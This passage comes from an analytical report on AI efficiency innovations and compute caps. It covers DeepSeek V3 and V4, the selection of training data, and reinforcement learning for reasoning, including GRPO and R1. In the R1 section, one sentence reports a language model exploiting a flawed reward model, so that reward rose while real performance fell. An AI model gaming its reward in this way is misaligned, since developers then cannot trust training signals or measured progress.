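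DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it in V3, and the accuracy loss relative to 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, and a Microsoft group had trained language models this way in 2023, in experiments that Barnett estimates used 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP. Zhao and colleagues claim only that no open large model had used it before V3.

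Multi-token prediction came from Meta, whose researchers trained models to predict several future tokens at once with separate output layers. DeepSeek changed the method so that each extra prediction builds on the one before. V3 predicts one extra token, which gives it more to learn from each text. This also speeds up the finished model, which predicts the second token ahead and then checks that prediction while calculating the token after it. If 80 to 90% of these predictions are right, each step produces 1.8 to 1.9 tokens on average. DeepSeek measured a 1.8-fold increase in speed.

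### What was DeepSeek's own

The table covers the main methods in V3 that DeepSeek invented, adapted or tested, with Barnett's estimates for DeepSeek's share of the work.

| Method | Earlier work | DeepSeek's part | DeepSeek's compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Grouped-query attention (Google) | New method | 1.56 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Mixtures of experts (MIT, Toronto, Google) | Smaller and shared experts | 1.19 × 10^23 |
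| Balancing without a loss | Balancing loss (Google) | New method | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta, 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP | Predictions in sequence | 1.74 × 10^23 |
| Filling gaps in text | OpenAI | Validation | 8.6 × 10^22 |
| 8-bit training | Nvidia, Microsoft, Graphcore | Smaller groups, larger model | no estimate |

The five estimates add up to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take five H100s eleven years. A cap of 10^21 FLOP per project would have ruled out all five projects as DeepSeek ran them. The other 12 of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for V3 came from outside DeepSeek, including the transformer, RoPE, AdamW and ZeRO.

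### The comparison with Llama

DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours to train, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. Simon Willison, a programmer quoted in InfoQ (2025), pointed out that this was eleven times as many GPU-hours for a model with slightly lower benchmark scores.

Almost all of the gap in GPU-hours comes from V3 doing fewer operations. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion on each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, and the two trained on similar amounts of text (14.8 and 15.6 trillion tokens). By the usual formula, V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 3.8 × 10^25. Dividing by the GPU-hours gives about 330 TFLOP/s per chip for V3 and 340 for Llama, so V3's chips ran no faster than Meta's despite the 8-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit training and careful scheduling probably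 made up for the slow links between chips and for the time that mixtures of experts lose to communication.

The elevenfold ratio overstates the algorithmic gain, because Llama 3.1 405B used more compute than its level of performance required. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model from September 2024, used none of DeepSeek's methods. It trained on 18 trillion tokens, using 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Alibaba reported results competitive with the 405-billion-parameter Llama. V3 did somewhat better than Qwen with 2.4 times less compute. Part of that gain comes from mixtures of experts, which Google developed, and part may come from better data.

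The GPU-hours also leave out earlier research. The five projects in the table would add about 16% to V3's operations, not counting any unreported failures. The GPU-hours also exclude compute that other companies spent on models whose outputs may have ended up in the training data. DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*.

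### Sparse attention and V4

Latent attention makes the cache smaller, but the cache still grows in proportion to the text, as *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) points out, and every new token still has to be compared with all earlier ones. In late 2025, DeepSeek added sparse attention, which reads only part of the cache. A small component called the lightning indexer first gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

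I(t,s) = Σ_j w_j(t) × max(0, q_j(t) · k(s))

The sum runs over a few small heads, and the weights w_j depend on the current token. The model then applies full attention only to the tokens with the highest scores, 2,048 according to *IndexCache* (2026). At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is 1.6% of the total. The indexer must still score every token. It does this with little compute, using 8-bit arithmetic, but its share of the work becomes significant on very long texts.

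*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model by continuing its training. The company first trained the indexer to imitate full attention while the rest of the model was frozen, then trained the whole model with sparse attention on about 944 billion tokens. By the usual formula, this second stage took 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the published experiments on latent attention.

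In April 2026, DeepSeek previewed V4, which accepts texts of a million tokens. The model combines two kinds of attention (*DeepSeek-V4* (2026)). One merges the cache of every few tokens into a single entry, then selects among the entries. The other merges far more tokens into each entry and reads all the entries. In V4-Flash, the smaller version, 21 layers select 512 entries each, and 20 read a cache compressed 128 to 1 (*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026)), or about 7,800 entries for a million tokens. DeepSeek said the best version of V4 fell "marginally" short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Republic World, *US-China AI Race Heats Up As DeepSeek’s V4 Lands With Huawei Chips*).

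It is unclear how restricted DeepSeek's hardware was by then. Huawei said that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of V4's training. An unnamed American official claimed that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, which would breach American policy (PC Gamer's *DeepSeek has reportedly denied Nvidia and AMD early access*). Nvidia called reports of such smuggling "far-fetched". In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), Will DePue recovered traces of V4-Flash's initial parameter values from the published model and reproduced them on physical Blackwell chips. This shows that Blackwell chips generated the initial values and makes it more likely, though not certain, that DeepSeek also used them for training. If so, we can learn less about scarcity from V4 than from V3.

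### Whether scarcity made the difference

The case for scarcity is that a company short of chips has more reason to look for savings. Epoch AI partly agrees, saying that laboratories with little compute may try riskier ideas because they have less to lose from an untested method than a company with a far larger training run. Barnett thinks a strict cap on compute could turn researchers towards innovations that take less compute to develop and suit small systems. He also concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because they already have enough hardware.

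Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute innovate faster overall. Experiments take compute, and even MiniMax and Z.ai, which have much less of it than the American leaders, spend more on experiments than on final training runs. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so companies with more compute can adopt them and keep their lead. Companies with less compute can also copy their rivals, but after learning of a method they still need perhaps three months to train a new model. Training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but only for companies that are behind. Epoch AI thinks original innovations rarely make up for a tenfold difference in compute, and its main exception, reasoning models, came from OpenAI.

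These positions are compatible, because scarcity can steer research towards efficiency without producing enough of it to catch up. The best evidence in V3 that scarcity steered research is the restricted routing and the avoidance of tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek's engineers explicitly link to the H800. Those choices are of little use to a company with faster links between chips. Latent attention is much more useful, but it saves memory, and the export rules reduced the H800's link speed rather than its memory. Anyone who serves long texts to many users wants a smaller cache. V3 also uses multi-token prediction, which Meta developed with no shortage of chips. Nobody can say which of DeepSeek's inventions would have appeared without the restrictions, because there is no unrestricted DeepSeek to compare with.

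DeepSeek has kept looking for more hardware. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority. In November 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* cited a Chinese press report that the company's next model would use Ascend chips.

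## Selecting better training data

DeepSeek-V3's lead over Qwen2.5 may come partly from better data, but neither company published its training text, so outsiders can't check. Lists of famous innovations also include little about data. They consist mostly of architectures and training methods, and many developers keep their choice of data secret. Yet in small models, better data may have saved more compute since 2019 than all the changes in model design.

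### Data compared with model design

One reason to suspect this is that some models with nearly the same design perform very differently. Alibaba's Qwen3 differs little from Meta's Llama 2 in architecture and training setup but performs far better. Alibaba trained it on more text, much of it written by other models to teach mathematics, coding and exam-style questions. This comparison can't separate the effect of the data's quality from the effect of its quantity. A better test is to train both old and new designs on both old and new data with equal compute.

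Two researchers did this in September 2026, and Gundlach and colleagues cite the experiment in a revised version of their paper. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public model recipe (an architecture with its optimizer and training settings) and one public text corpus. They trained combinations of these at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best model size at each budget. Some text is easier to predict, so loss is not comparable between corpora, and they instead scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

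| | Model recipe | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenWebText, pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted |
| 2025 | OLMo-2, from Ai2 | Ultra-FineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the web |
| Compute-equivalent gain at 10^19 FLOP | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Average gain per year | 1.24 | 1.51 |

Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of 44, but the combined improvement was only a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. The researchers still consider the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, a sum of one fixed effect for the recipe and another for the corpus explains 88% of the variation in scores. Both results can be true because equal increases in score need not save equal amounts of compute.

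The experiment has three main weaknesses:

- **Scale.** Five H100s can perform 10^19 FLOP in under two hours, enough for a model of roughly 300 million parameters. Many changes in model design exist to keep much larger runs stable or affordable, and those benefits don't show at this size. Large models may also have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text, which would make careful selection less valuable.
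- **Benchmark.** OLMES rewards knowledge of ordinary English prose. The Pile, a corpus that includes program code, patents and parliamentary debates, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. A coding test might well reverse that order.
- **Tuning.** The researchers searched for good learning rates at only five combinations of model and data size, and used a formula for the rest. For OLMo-2 they used settings that Ai2 had already worked out for small models. They expect the true uncertainty about model recipes to be larger than their error bars.

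Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better data gave a threefold gain at most, though they ran no data experiments and call the figure highly uncertain. They base it on a 2024 comparison in which most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of each other at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The best new corpus in that comparison had a claimed gain of about tenfold. The threefold and twelvefold estimates therefore differ largely because they cover different corpora. If both are roughly right, much of the twelvefold gain came in 2024 and 2025, too late to explain the progress that Ho and colleagues measured up to 2023.

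### From web pages to training text

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that dates back to 2007. Developers turn it into training text in three steps.

**Extraction** separates the text of a page from its menus, adverts and code. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of every page, but this text keeps much of the clutter. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the output of two dedicated extraction programs. The comparison used CORE, an average score over 22 tasks on which guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100. Models trained on the programs' output scored 24.1 and 24.5, and a model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7.

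**Deduplication** removes repeated text. A common method, MinHash, finds near-copies without comparing every pair of documents in full. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, list every five-word sequence in a document, use a hash function to turn each one into a number, and keep the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals s, the share of their sequences that they have in common. Penedo and colleagues repeat this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. If all eight numbers in any group match, they treat the documents as duplicates. The chance of that is

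P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Two documents that share half their sequences have a 5% chance of counting as duplicates. The chance rises to 77% if they share three quarters, and to above 99.9% if they share nine tenths.

**Filtering** removes text that a model is unlikely to learn much from. Simple rules remove some of it, such as Penedo and colleagues' rule of dropping pages on which at most 12% of lines end with punctuation. To remove more, developers train a classifier, a small program, on examples of good text and ordinary web text. It then scores new pages by how closely they resemble the good examples. Li and colleagues got the best results with fastText, a very simple classifier based on words and short phrases. Keeping only the 10% of pages it scored highest raised the CORE score from 27.5 to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave a score of 28.6.

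Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing data. Developers instead train identical small models on each candidate corpus and compare their scores. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their web snapshots, which deleted up to 90% of the oldest ones but hardly improved the models. They then trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had deleted from it, after removing duplicates within the deleted text. The second model scored better, and much of the kept text was adverts and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked well and kept five times as much text.

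### The inventors and their budgets

The early work took little compute. At Facebook, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (*CCNet*, 2019) used a simple language model trained on Wikipedia to score web pages, ranking highest those that resembled an encyclopedia. Processing a snapshot of the web took 8.5 hours on 5,000 CPU cores. To test the selected text, they trained BERT models in four languages for up to two days each on 16 V100 GPUs. Training on this text instead of Wikipedia raised accuracy on a language-understanding test from 82.8% to 85.0% in English and from 57.3% to 64.3% in Urdu, which has a much smaller Wikipedia.

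The volunteers at EleutherAI tried variety instead, combining 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions and chat logs, in *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021). They trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text, one on The Pile, one on unfiltered Common Crawl and one on CC-100, a corpus filtered with Facebook's method. The value of the filter depended heavily on the test. The model trained on CC-100 did better than the one trained on unfiltered Common Crawl on two standard language-modelling benchmarks, WikiText and LAMBADA, but worse on The Pile's own test text. Gao and colleagues suspect that it did worse there because the filter had discarded whatever did not look like Wikipedia.

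Later projects ran far more tests. Hugging Face trained over 70 models for FineWeb, using about 80,000 H100 GPU-hours. That would take five H100s almost two years and cost about $160,000 at $2 an hour. DataComp-LM was larger still. Researchers from 23 institutions, mostly universities but also others such as Apple and the Toyota Research Institute, ran 416 experiments and then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens. A German supercomputing centre gave them computing time.

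The table gives rough totals, calculated from the usual formula or from GPU time at 30% utilisation. The figures for DataComp-LM and Ultra-FineWeb cover only part of the work.

| Corpus | Main developers | Tests counted | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCNet | Facebook | 8 BERT models | up to 8 × 10^20 |
| The Pile | EleutherAI | 3 models | 3 × 10^20 for each pass through the data |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | over 70 models | 9 × 10^22 |
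| DataComp-LM | universities, Apple, Toyota | final model and ten earlier ones | over 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Ultra-FineWeb | ModelBest, Tsinghua and Soochow universities | base model and six others | over 10^22 |

University work can therefore need a lot of compute, but most of DataComp-LM's compute went into validation. The final model alone took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The eight tests that identified fastText as the best filter took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP in total, or 16 days on five H100s.

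Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, reduced the compute such tests need. Training a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100 GPU-hours. They instead train a nearly finished model on another 10 billion tokens, 30% of them from the candidate corpus, which takes about 110 hours. They first had to train that base model on 1.1 trillion tokens. At the same rate, that takes about 13,200 hours, so the method saves compute overall only from the thirteenth test onwards. A group that can start from somebody else's unfinished model saves compute from the first test.

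### Whether small tests predict large results

Li and colleagues measured this by training models of several sizes on ten versions of their data. They compared the smaller models' scores with those of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which each took 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP to train.

| Parameters in the small model | Compute per test (FLOP) | Correlation with the large models |
|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 2.0 × 10^19 | 0.838 |
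| 1.4 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 0.956 |
| 2.8 billion | 9.4 × 10^20 | 0.982 |

They describe these as rank correlations but label them Pearson's r, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line rather than how well the rankings agree. If they are Pearson's r, the smallest models' scores account for 70% of the variation in the large models' scores. That is enough to weed out bad corpora, but perhaps not to choose between two good ones. The large models in this comparison also took only about 1/600 of the compute that DeepSeek-V3 did.

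Wang and colleagues report a case in which the order did change with more training. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb that Hugging Face selected for educational value. After 8 billion tokens, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, than one trained on FineWeb. After 380 billion tokens, the FineWeb model was ahead on HellaSwag and several other tests. Penedo and colleagues had found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on school and exam questions after 350 billion tokens, so the choice of test matters as well as scale. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were smaller than they would have liked.

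There is good evidence that the gain persists well beyond 10^19 FLOP. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of the DataComp-LM corpus scored 48.9 on CORE. Meta's Llama 2 7B scored 49.2, but it was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about seven times as much compute. The DataComp-LM model scored higher on MMLU, 50.8 to 45.8. To check whether MMLU questions had leaked into their corpus, Li and colleagues removed the matches they found and trained again, and the score did not fall.

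The final DataComp-LM model also came close to Llama 3 8B on MMLU, scoring 63.7 to Llama's 66.2, with 6.6 times less compute. The difference in compute probably overstates the benefit of the data, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal ratio.

Large training runs can also run short of good text. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, so a developer training on as much text as DeepSeek-V3 would have to repeat it more than eleven times. A compute-optimal run of 10^21 FLOP needs only about 58 billion tokens, less than 5% of that corpus. Small laboratories can therefore use much stricter filters than large ones without running out of text.

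### How a cap would affect this work

Much data research would still be possible under a cap. Barnett suggests that a limit on operations could reset regularly, for example by allowing 10^21 FLOP a month. That is enough for 50 of DataComp-LM's smallest tests or four of the next size up. Laboratories could also divide the tests among themselves, because each one is a separate training run. Barnett's proposed hardware cap counts only chips made for AI, and much of the filtering doesn't need them. Wang and colleagues estimate that fastText can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors, while a filter based on a language model needs about 6,000 hours of H100 time.

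But small laboratories' recent gains also depend partly on compute that others have already used to train large models. To build FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 web pages, then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. Training the Llama model took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, roughly 70 times the compute Hugging Face used in its own tests. Wang and colleagues' good examples included pages that language models had graded and educational text that language models had written. Developers also train directly on text that larger models have written, including worked solutions to reasoning problems.

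DataComp-LM compared sets of good examples for training a classifier to filter data. The best set combined popular explanations from a Reddit forum with OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the resulting data had a CORE score of 41.0. The score was 37.5 with examples from Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit, similar to those OpenAI had used for GPT-3. RefinedWeb, a corpus with no classifier filtering, had scored 36.9 at the same scale. It is unclear how much of the lead came from GPT-4, because people wrote the Reddit explanations and Li and colleagues' main comparison does not test the two sources separately.

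## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

A model can also learn from its own attempts at problems whose answers are known. It writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker compares their final answers with the correct one. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that reached the correct answer. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its outputs rather than by imitating examples. This method needs only problems and a way to check the results, such as an answer key for mathematics or test cases for code.

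OpenAI drew wide attention to reinforcement learning for reasoning with its o1 model in September 2024 but did not explain how it trained the model. DeepSeek published a working recipe four months later. Most parts of the recipe were already public. DeepSeek's final training runs used about a twentieth as many GPU-hours as it took to train the model they started from.

### STaR and checking the steps

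Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described a simple version of the method at Stanford and Google:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. A program keeps the solutions that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a justification. The program keeps the justification but removes the hint.
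4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept, then repeat the process with the improved model.

STaR used EleutherAI's GPT-J on chips that Google lent through its research programme. With this method, GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-J scored 60.0% when trained to give answers directly, and GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% with the same direct training. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-J rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%. GPT-2 was too weak for the method to work even on simple addition.

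STaR also keeps solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which happens often on multiple-choice questions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI checked every step instead. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a model to recognise faulty ones. This model was better at picking correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. But about 20% of the labels were wrong, according to Shao, Wang and colleagues in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

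### Comparing answers within a group

Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in February 2024. The usual method at the time was PPO, which OpenAI had published in 2017. PPO trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the reward a partial solution will eventually earn. GRPO drops this second model and compares several answers to the same question with each other. If the answers earn rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

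A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose a model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely, whereas STaR discards wrong answers. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

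In the form DeepSeek later used for R1, the training program adjusts the model to increase

(1/G) Σ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − βD

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits how much one update can gain from a single answer. With ε = 0.2, for example, making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely, or a wrong one less than 0.8 times as likely, brings no further benefit. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier reference copy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

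Dropping the second model reduces the memory needed from 34 bytes per parameter with PPO to 18 with GRPO. These figures count 16 bytes for each model in training and 2 for the reference copy, but exclude any reward model and activations. By this estimate, five H100s could train a model of about 22 billion parameters with GRPO, compared with 12 billion with PPO.

Shao and colleagues tested GRPO by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 144,000 maths questions, with the model generating 64 answers to each. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. One pass through all the questions would take at most about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which is within a small compute budget. But DeepSeek had already trained the underlying model on 500 billion tokens of mathematics, code and other text, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP on top of its earlier training.

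The rewards in these experiments came from a trained model that scored the answers. In November 2024, Ai2 released Tülu 3, a set of models with a fully public post-training recipe. In the recipe's last stage, the model earned a reward only if a program confirmed that its answer was correct or that it had followed an instruction. Ai2 called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

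### From o1 to R1

OpenAI had released o1 two months before Tülu 3. The company published test results and two graphs showing that accuracy on a maths competition rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used, both in reinforcement learning and in answering the questions. The graphs did not show how much compute was used. OpenAI did not disclose the training algorithm, the training problems or the model's size, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Other companies learned that the approach worked and that more compute improved it, but they had to work out the method themselves.

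*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) described two models, and a revised version appeared in Nature that September. The researchers trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to the DeepSeek-V3 base model, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

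They avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because a language model can learn to exploit a reward model's flaws. When they used a reward model to judge helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance on programming contests fell.

Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back to check its work. But the answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions before applying reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 examples and ran a broader round of reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, explains that DeepSeek could safely add rewards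 based on human preferences in this last round because the model's reasoning was already well established.

The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3 after its ordinary post-training and with OpenAI's own figures for o1.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths competition) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths competition) | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% | not given |
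| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% | not given |

Leaked test questions can't explain all of the improvement, because scores also rose on the Chinese competition, which took place after DeepSeek had finished collecting its pretraining data.

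Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 at the same time as R1. It scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning that, like R1's, was based mainly on checked answers. Moonshot used a different algorithm from GRPO, but it also trained without a second model to predict rewards or a reward model for individual steps. Two companies arrived at similar designs within months of o1, so the details of GRPO were probably not essential.

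### The cost of R1 and its base model

Guo and colleagues give the GPU time for each stage, priced at $2 an hour. The table adds the earlier figure for DeepSeek-V3.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $5.6 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three stages cost $294,000 in total. That excludes the base model, V3, which took 19 times as many GPU-hours. It also excludes earlier experiments on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, whose results persuaded DeepSeek to try the method on V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including its base model, and speculatively guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1.

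At 30% utilisation, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would come to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because GPUs generating text one token at a time spend much of it waiting for data from memory. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, generating them, comparing them with a reference copy of the model and training on them would take about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Both figures are well above a small budget. Five H100s would need more than two years for R1-Zero alone, and they could not hold the model's 671 billion parameters in memory.

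### How much pretraining it replaced

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which would make it one of the largest single gains on record. In its 2026 essay, Epoch AI still described the gain as much larger than those from most other innovations.

The figure is rough and depends heavily on the benchmark. R1 doubled V3's score on AIME but gained only 2.3 points on MMLU and 7 on software repairs. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gain in software to slow tests, which kept them from applying much reinforcement learning to such tasks. Reinforcement learning could therefore replace a great deal of pretraining for a model meant for maths, but would replace little for one meant to have broad factual knowledge.

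The estimate also covers only training. Reasoning models produce much longer answers, and an answer of 8,000 tokens takes about 16 times as much compute as one of 500 from the same model. Part of the compute saved in training is therefore used later, each time the model answers a question.

### Why it worked in 2024

The most common explanation is that earlier base models were too weak. The arithmetic of GRPO supports this, because a model learns from a question only if at least one answer in the group is right. A model that solves a question 15% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a 1% solve rate, the chance is 15%, and at 0.1% it is less than 2%, so a weak model would use nearly all its compute on groups of wrong answers.

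Shao and colleagues found more direct evidence. When their model answered the same question many times, its most common answer was right more often after reinforcement learning, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. The training seemed to make the model more consistent at solving problems it could already sometimes solve.

Guo and colleagues write that R1-Zero's base model was also pretrained on many worked solutions and on web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's self-checking therefore had some basis in its pretraining data, though reinforcement learning made it far more frequent. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common during training.

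But a strong base model was not enough. The model in *DeepSeekMath* could already solve nearly half of the MATH problems, so it had plenty of correct answers to learn from, yet reinforcement learning raised its score by only 5 points. Its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, which left little room to correct a mistake by starting again. R1-Zero could write 32,768 tokens, and its accuracy jumped when DeepSeek later doubled that limit.

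Generating long answers had also come to take less computing time. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues avoided generating ten solutions per question partly because it took ten times as long. Shao and colleagues later said that faster text generation, including PagedAttention, was important to how well a model can explore different solutions. University work on using chips more efficiently probably helped make this kind of training practical.

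Researchers also had good reason to pursue more complicated methods. In Shao and colleagues' own experiments, rewarding individual steps worked better than rewarding only final answers. R1 showed that the simpler reward could succeed when the model was stronger and the answers and training were much longer. A laboratory limited to small models would have seen the earlier result and might reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that the more complicated methods were necessary.

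A cap of 10^21 FLOP per project would have allowed the GRPO experiment but not the training of the model it started from. GPT-J, pretrained with about 15 times as much compute as the cap, solved only 3% of grade-school math problems before it was trained with STaR. Better data would now produce a stronger model for the same compute, so a small laboratory might still find that reinforcement learning helps somewhat on easy problems, but it would be much less likely to discover how much the method can improve a model.

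### How the training scales

Companies quickly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI used over ten times as much for o3 as for o1. To find out which methods are worth running at that scale, the researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips at Meta, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Several of them had university affiliations but did the work at Meta.

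They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve as training compute C grows:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Different methods have different ceilings, so a short test can favour a method that would do worse in a longer run. Suppose two methods start at 0.20 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway from its starting score to its ceiling after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.60 and takes 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The first leads by 0.35 to 0.30 after 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads by 0.54 to 0.48 after 16,000.

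Khatri and colleagues could often detect this by fitting the curve to the early part of a run. They used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run to predict the next 50,000, and the prediction was close. The successful recipe, ScaleRL, combined existing methods. One of its most valuable parts was MiniMax's fix for small rounding differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them. The fix, which calculates the last layer more precisely, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. MiniMax has far less compute than Meta, so this was another discovery by a smaller company that a larger one validated.

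Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to a larger model, a mixture of experts from Meta's Llama 4 family, and its performance approached a substantially higher ceiling than that of the 8-billion-parameter model. This is further evidence that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

A hardware cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s would allow two GB200 GPUs. They would take about 12 weeks to run one of the study's preliminary tests of 4,000 GPU-hours, 11 months for a run of 16,000 GPU-hours, and nearly six years for the longest run. A cap of 10^21 FLOP per project would be stricter, ending a run after about 370 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because the early results were too unstable to predict the rest. They warn that the need for large experiments already sidelines most academic researchers. A smaller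 model's results might stabilise sooner, but the study did not test how small the model could be.

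## Low-budget replications of reasoning training

Khatri and colleagues' study at Meta took over 400,000 GPU-hours. In January and February 2025, university groups announced reasoning models that they had trained for less than $5,000, and in some cases less than $500. All the groups started from open models that Alibaba or DeepSeek had trained. Some distilled a stronger model, and others used reinforcement learning.

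### Learning from a stronger model's solutions

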